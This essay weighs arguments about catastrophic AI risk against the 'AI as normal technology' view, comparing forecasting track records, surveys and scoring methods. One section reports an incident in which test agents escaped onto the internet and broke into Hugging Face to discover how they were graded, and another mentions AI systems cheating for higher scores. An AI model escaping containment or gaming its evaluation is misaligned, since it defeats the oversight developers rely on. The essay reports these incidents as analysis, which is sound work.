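At 90% each, the total would be 66%. That is still a terrible risk, but it doesn't justify the title.

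Scott Alexander's estimates show where someone who takes the danger seriously can disagree. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he considers the first AI systems that people could no longer stop from eliminating humanity. He gives a 50% chance that these systems would want to eliminate humanity if companies made only the safety effort that normal business incentives encourage, and a 20% chance with their current effort. He also gives a 30% chance that, if humanity survives, something else permanently limits its future, such as a dictatorship. The 20% and 30% estimates together imply a 44% chance of some lasting disaster (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), but less than half of that comes from AI wanting to eliminate humanity.

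Alexander is more hopeful partly because he thinks AI no smarter than the best human researchers might solve alignment before anyone builds an unstoppable system, since companies could run millions of copies of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI clever enough to solve alignment to be too dangerous to trust with the problem. This point of disagreement is useful because people can find out whether AI does good alignment research, and whether humans can tell when it doesn't, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

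Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason not to split their argument. They describe their essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", with assumptions, vocabulary and predictions that reinforce one another. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they candidly accept that this worldview can look almost tautological, and add that opposing worldviews can look that way to the people who hold them. Because their view can seem true by definition, it is difficult to test.

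Their opponents split it for them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- There are strict limits on how fast AI can improve.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
- Control is enough without alignment.
- Policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
- Nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

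Slow diffusion alone would give little protection against disaster. Alexander gives an even chance that AI would be doing half of all office and other knowledge work less than ten years after it became able to do 90% of it. He also gives an even chance that AI would surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields within four years of the same starting point. A laboratory could therefore have a superintelligence while most offices were still learning to use an earlier system. Someone who agreed with everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about factories and hospitals could still fear what a laboratory might develop.

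### What the critics found

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer far less evidence than their title suggests. Much of the book is theoretical argument and parables, and one of its three parts is an invented story about an AI system called Sable. The critics have an interest in the matter, since they founded a company that aims to automate work, and they mention that people accuse them of helping to destroy the world. But their criticism is fair, because the book's comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unintended goals, not how often it does or how many of those goals would be deadly.

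Alexander gives some evidence on the other side, noting that current language models seem surprisingly friendly and appear to know a good deal about human values, which people once feared would be impossible to teach them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that knowing what people value isn't the same as wanting it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also treats the argument as depending on open questions.

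The claim that developers can't reliably control their systems' goals is better supported, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of it. In their statement with the AI 2027 authors, they agree that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows from this.

Yudkowsky and Soares have answered objections at length on the book's website, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both work. Each chapter has a page with replies to common questions and details that the book left out. But a title like theirs leaves little room for a small revision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they sincerely believe it and also think the public will respond better to a blunt message than to a cautious one.

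Narayanan and Kapoor have better data, but their data support a narrower claim than they make. Institutions choose and approve the kind of software they studied, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot on a phone without asking anyone. They also give figures for generative AI, which 40% of American adults had used by August 2024 but which accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures show that use was light less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, but they don't show that it will stay light for decades.

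Alexander thinks AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that early computers were expensive and that such comparisons ignore how many hours people spend using each technology. Both points are reasonable, so a comparison with computers can't settle how fast AI is spreading unless the two sides agree on what to measure.

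Two other critics question the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response from oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, makes a better point. It reads Narayanan's comments as a prediction of gradual progress, over a few decades, towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is what he expects, he disagrees with many AI researchers more about the pace of change than about where it leads.

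### Whether a probability of extinction can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating one. They made this argument in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and again in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Car insurers can base a probability on a record of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate one from the rules and the cards, but nobody has a useful record or a precise model for human extinction by AI. The published figures are therefore personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and a government that uses one in a cost-benefit calculation gets a result no more reliable than that judgment.

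titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example of the difficulty. Someone could extrapolate from the deaths that AI has caused so far and would probably get a tiny chance of extinction. But that figure would describe existing systems, not the future ones that people fear.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends such numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others see who makes accurate predictions about AI, and that policymakers can use these probabilities alongside scenarios and other kinds of forecast. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress over the next few years, but it is weaker for extinction forecasts, which nobody will be able to score.

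In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They argue, for example, that allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI would create single points of failure. They may be right, but this is also a judgment about an unprecedented situation.

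How much the unreliability matters depends on what a policy costs. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction s of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. If p is the probability of that catastrophe, the measure is worthwhile when:

p > C / (s × L)

With invented values of C = 1, s = 10% and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1%. In the 2023 debate, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, so they would disagree about this measure, and nobody has the data to show which of them is right. If the measure cost a hundredth as much, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both should support it.

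The objection is therefore strong against using a precise figure to justify an expensive policy, but weak against cheap precautions. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, which favours steps that would help no matter who turns out to be right, such as whistleblower protection and early warning systems. The calculation also leaves out their concern that some policies could make catastrophe more likely. For such a policy, s would be negative and no probability of catastrophe would justify the cost.

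Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a speculative risk is less convincing. They define it as one for which further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. But until then, a 2% chance was a good reason to keep observing the asteroid. Calling the risk of AI catastrophe speculative likewise doesn't make it a low priority, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a major goal.

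*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who claim no special knowledge of AI, recommends examining the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind any probability estimate. That is sound advice, but it isn't an argument against using probabilities, since Carlsmith tried to do the same thing by assigning a probability to each of his premises.

### What would count against them

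The joint statement with the AI 2027 authors followed a two-day workshop in July 2025 and appeared in Asterisk magazine that November. Some of the statement's authors went to the workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Yudkowsky and Soares did not co-write the statement.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that outsiders should audit AI companies, and that a rapid increase in AI ability would be dangerous if it happened in secret. This agreement is encouraging for policy. But if both camps expect the same things until 2029, events that match those expectations won't show which camp is right about what happens afterwards.

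Both sides agreed that one decisive test is whether anyone builds and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply. If that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful, though they think their framework might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI. The three AI 2027 forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

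Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast has no comparable test. It would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and humanity survived, but no sensible person would run that experiment. If researchers first learn how to give AI the goals they want, they will no longer be using present methods, and the forecast won't apply.

Weaker systems could still provide some evidence about stronger ones. If AI became easier to align as it grew more capable, readers should worry less. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that good behaviour in weak systems is weak evidence of how strong ones will behave, but then bad behaviour in weak systems can't be strong evidence for their view either.

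### How each side explained the events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Soares called it "GPT's first felony". The essay compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that went wrong and infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet. It argues that such accidents are almost welcome because they lead people to prepare for deliberate attacks.

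Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. These are real concessions, because their original essay treated risk as coming mainly from deployment and relied partly on market forces to keep AI under control, but these agents escaped during a test at one of the leading companies.

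They also think much of their view has held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, and these agents attracted worldwide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The dates make this a little less comforting. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

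Narayanan and Kapoor now argue that control can keep up with AI if companies and governments invest enough in it. This makes their forecast harder to test, because if control fails, they can say the investment was too small. They do name one test of their approach, which is whether public anger over the incidents makes companies change their behavior.

The incident is also mixed evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. It supports their claim that training produces behaviour nobody intended. But the agents were trying to understand a test, not to get rid of people, and OpenAI got a warning and another chance. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks the agents followed nearly the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) explains that the main things missing were the ambition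 to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. Those are the two things Yudkowsky and Soares most need to show, so the incident leaves the most disputed part of their argument unresolved.

### When expert opinion moves

Christiano's forecasts show how a dissenter's position can change. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, timelines that the interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, called relatively modest. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can.

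The odds at 95% are 19 times the odds at Christiano's 50% and about 360 times the odds at the 5% from the 2023 survey. Yudkowsky and Soares still dissent from Christiano's view, but they are far closer to him than to the typical researcher in that survey. Narayanan and Kapoor are far from him, even though their main conclusions have hardly changed.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reports that his post had more than 125 million views. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a day later Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers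 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents these statements as support for Coxon from leading figures.

None of this shows what the typical AI researcher now thinks. People who are alarmed have more reason to make public statements than people who aren't, and journalists have more reason to report their statements. Even a long list of signatures can represent a small share of a field. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes as urgent. Even if every signatory had been an AI researcher, they would have equaled only about 1% of the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its December 2024 survey.

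A phrase like "meaningful risk" is also hard to compare with a survey answer, since one person might use it for 3% and another for 40%. The latest survey is out of date for this comparison, because researchers answered it long before the break-in at Hugging Face. If a new survey gave a median of 30%, someone who still said 10% would become a dissenter on the reassuring side, with odds about a quarter of the median's.

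A shift like that wouldn't show that the experts had accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons. Christiano bases his warning on AI systems that learn to cheat for higher scores and on the possibility that AI will automate its own development. His warning doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost any goal a superintelligence might have would lead it to kill everyone. Zvi notes that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016. Christiano's forecast became far more urgent mainly because he now expects powerful AI much sooner.

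## How the forecasts have scored so far

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly AI would learn mathematics. They bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's statement of the wager, puts his probability of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky's above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

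The Brier score squares the gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better. For the gold medal, a forecast of 16% scores (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71 and one of 8% scores 0.85. A forecast of 2%, close to what superforecasters gave in the 2022 persuasion tournament, scores 0.96. All three are much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, which favors neither outcome.

The score rewards honesty over many questions. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the score they can expect is:

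q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating. Luck still matters a great deal on a single question, because an event that someone correctly gives a 16% chance will happen about one time in six and make the forecast look wrong.

### What the olympiad wager settled

Christiano proposed giving credit according to the ratio of their two probabilities. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Failure was only 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's figure as on Yudkowsky's (92% against 84%), so he would gain very little from it. He later added that neither of them had studied the question carefully, and that it would be reasonable for readers not to change their minds much.

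There was also some doubt about whether the models met the terms of the bet. Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted the bet to depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. One reader thought the July results fell just short of the agreed standard but were close to a win for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's forecast was certainly more accurate than Christiano's.

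The problems themselves were a stroke of luck for him. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six were easy or medium by olympiad standards, which had happened only once before since 2000. Existing systems could already solve problems about that hard. Christiano had seen this coming. He warned that with four contests to choose from, AI might well get an easy set, and he was more confident that it couldn't solve the hardest problem, to which he gave less than 4%. Neither model solved the hardest one in 2025. (That isn't a clear success for him, since Google's AlphaProof had solved one of the hard problems in 2024.)

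One trader reported betting the market's price down from 58% to 40% long before the result. Even a 40% forecast scores 0.36, about half Yudkowsky's score (lower is better). The wager therefore favours Yudkowsky over Christiano on one question about the speed of AI, but it doesn't show that either was good at forecasting it.

### The tournament's first results

The persuasion tournament gives a better comparison because many people answered the same questions. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

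| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average Brier score* | 0.82 | 0.58 |

(The last row is calculated from the probabilities above it.)

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. But every event in this table happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would score well on it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

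The AI results are misleading without the climate results. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

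Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the extended trend. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting AI's progress should therefore first show that they did better than a simple extension of the trend.

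### Benchmarks and revenue since 2025

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly early in their careers. As a group, they disagreed sharply with typical AI researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results.

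The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has forecast some of the same trends for 2026. In the table, the outcomes for LEAP's forecasts come from the institute, and the last row comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a full year at its current rate of income.

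| Question | Who answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
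| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The dissenters in the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks well. Some of them also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the survey's five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. The respondents tended to assume revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

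They were less accurate about AI risks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' hacking risk, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their Brier scores on these questions average 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Their main mistake was doubting that AI could meaningfully help someone with little training in biology.

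Cotra came third in the survey, although she had greatly underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress in her 2020 report. A forecaster who has made one large public error may be worth listening to on the next question, particularly if they have worked out why they made it.

LEAP's experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The 2026 forecast therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over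 time, which may explain the difference. The experts underestimated progress by either figure, but one small set of problems is a poor guide to the size of their error.

Superforecasters were not always the most cautious. Their median forecast for METR's time horizon was 3.5 hours, slightly above the experts' 3.4. When that survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and both groups expected it to take until December to double. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes less than three weeks later.

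### A mathematical proof nobody has checked yet

The Millennium Prize problems are famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like these in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the proof holds up, the survey forecast will be the largest miss of all. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd says validation could take several years.

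Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening that year. The 5% forecast scores a terrible 0.90 if the proof is correct, but an excellent 0.0025 if the proof contains a fatal error and nobody solves another problem this year. It is therefore too early to count the forecast on either side.

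People also tend to read too much into a median date. Researchers who named 2054 thought the event as likely to come after that year as before it, and some may have given it a fair chance of coming within a few years. A solution as early as 2026 would count heavily against them only if they had given it almost no chance.

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results also began as claims by OpenAI. If even a modest share of them hold up when checked, Marcus's dismissal will look much worse than a cautious probability would have.

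### How the published scenarios have done

Most forecasters in these surveys gave only a number, while *AI 2027* gave a detailed story. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the part of its own story that covers 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the story had described.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
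| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the authors' 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as they expected. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75%, but to their credit, they preferred the less flattering method of averaging by category, which gives 65%. Their verdict that most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace deserves more suspicion, because vague predictions are easier to mark as correct. They acknowledge that one of these was already true when they published it.

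At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% of the scenario's pace. He also notes that AI 2027 had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Events have therefore moved only a little more slowly than in a scenario that many people considered absurdly fast.

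AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, had an earlier success with "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander praises it as almost entirely right. Two of the errors he lists were events that Kokotajlo predicted too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone can check the dates.

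Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, four open or too recent to grade, and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that AI models anyone can download would fall away.

Todd finds in his review that company leaders, who are often accused of hype, have forecast surprisingly well. They were usually a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. That record is useful for interpreting a prediction about next year, but the same error would matter far more over longer periods. If events took up to three times as long as predicted, something forecast to happen in five years could take fifteen.

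Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide a much bigger test of the companies' judgment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with some intermediate steps would have been better.

### Where caution was right

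Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now have been right, according to Todd, who was one of them. This is a success for cautious views of AI, but it doesn't distinguish them well from bolder ones, because many people who expected fast technical progress also expected its economic effects to lag.

Some alarming predictions have failed too. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted that by the end of 2025, 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and a few said more than 5%, because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

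AI has also sped up AI research less than its most enthusiastic users supposed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced developers took longer to complete tasks with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. In a later survey, the typical member of Anthropic's technical staff said that AI had doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project now thinks that it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers when it published AI 2027. This is a serious error for that forecast, because its fast dates depend on AI accelerating its own development.

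The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people who expect rapid progress predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Most of these results fit that description. Revenue is an exception, because even unusually bullish forecasters expected about half of what the companies earned, and the billions of dollars customers paid suggest that they find AI useful.

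### Does being right about benchmarks make someone right about risk?

Participants in the tournament answered both short-run questions and questions about long-run risks, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The short-run results so far are therefore little reason to trust either worried forecasters or sceptics more about 2100.

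That doesn't prove accuracy is irrelevant. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and how well someone forecasts hydrogen prices may reveal little about how well they forecast AI. But the AI Digest survey, which was almost entirely about AI, gives a similar result. People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored only very slightly better on the benchmarks than people who expected it by then.

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon. Erdil expects it to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, so rising scores can't settle their disagreement.

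There are also fewer separate tests than there seem to be. For the four AI results in the tournament, the experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But if all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, they amount to one test, and the factor is between 2.2 and 3.7. The true factor is probably much closer to the second figure.

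Todd's own misses show the same thing. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also far too low. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he attributes both errors mainly to his decision to hedge. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the old one. The faster trend continued, and a forecaster who had assumed it would could have got several questions right with that one guess.

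And that guess was about speed. Even if the benchmark results convinced superforecasters that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, their earlier answers imply that their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would rise only from about 0.2% to 1%. To go any higher they would have to change their minds about whether people can control AGI once it exists, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't test that. (Faster progress does matter a little here, because it leaves less time to make AI safe.)

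More results will arrive in 2030. One tournament question, again about the speed of AI progress, asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

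Avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI until 2100 would be only weak evidence about which side of the 2023 debate forecast better. In the final forecasts, the median sceptic gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptic's forecast by a ratio of only 1.25. A gold medal gave stronger evidence between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts.

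### AI systems as forecasters

People who trust neither side might hope to use AI as a neutral judge, since AI systems have become good at short-range forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still modestly ahead. They also reported that Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the best systems and the superforecasters.

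Superforecasters predicted AI's progress at forecasting better than others did, which is not true of every part of AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a LEAP survey their median date for AI beating the benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Perhaps they were less sceptical than usual because they knew what forecasting involves.

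Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, disputes that AI has caught up with them. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated them, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. The institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment also objects that AI forecasts can copy the market. When GPT-4.5 saw prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The copier line* adds that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, so most entries would have improved by copying it exactly.

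A Metaculus contest from the first months of 2026 avoids the problem of old human forecasts. It compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, which could easily be chance, whereas they had won by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's professionals always win by a large margin is therefore out of date, but so far the evidence shows only a near tie.

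All those questions resolved within about five months. Nobody has a record of AI systems or people forecasting events decades away. Most questions about long-run risk are also conditional, such as the chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives or if governments pass a certain law. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it covers only simple questions about whether something will happen by a given date and leaves conditional questions for later. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to thought the best systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

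Policy questions are harder still, because they ask about causes. If AI accidents were more common in countries that regulate AI strictly, that might only mean that accidents lead governments to regulate. To find out whether AI can tell cause from effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This is a clever way to get answers that the real world can't provide, but a system that understands cause and effect in a game may still misjudge a new technology.

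Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is the weakness that matters most here. The 5% forecast for a Millennium problem came from leading AI systems as well as people. One possible cause is the standard instructions Metaculus gives its own bots, which advise putting extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is excellent advice for most questions, but it is also where the sceptics in the 2023 debate started, so a bot that follows it favours their side of the argument about AI from the outset.

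## How much weight the expert majority should get

Track records so far are of little help in judging who is right about catastrophe, so readers still have to decide how far to defer to the majority. Deference means adopting other people's view because of who they are, without judging their argument. Philosophers have worked out careful rules for deference, mostly using examples much simpler than AI.

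### Splitting the difference with an equal

Two friends watch a close horse race. One is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did, and each thinks the other is just as good a judge. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that each should then be 50% confident in their own answer. He calls this the equal weight view. It applies to disagreements with an epistemic peer, meaning someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree.

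In his main argument, he supposes that you favoured yourself instead, and gave yourself a 70% chance of being right each time. After many races, you would be almost sure that you were the better judge, without ever learning a result. That would be absurd, because your only evidence would be that your friend kept disagreeing with you.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same research. One gives a 65% chance to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. The first doctor can't reasonably order the treatment while admitting that the other opinion is just as well supported. Agreeing to disagree is harder to defend when something depends on the answer, as it does with AI.

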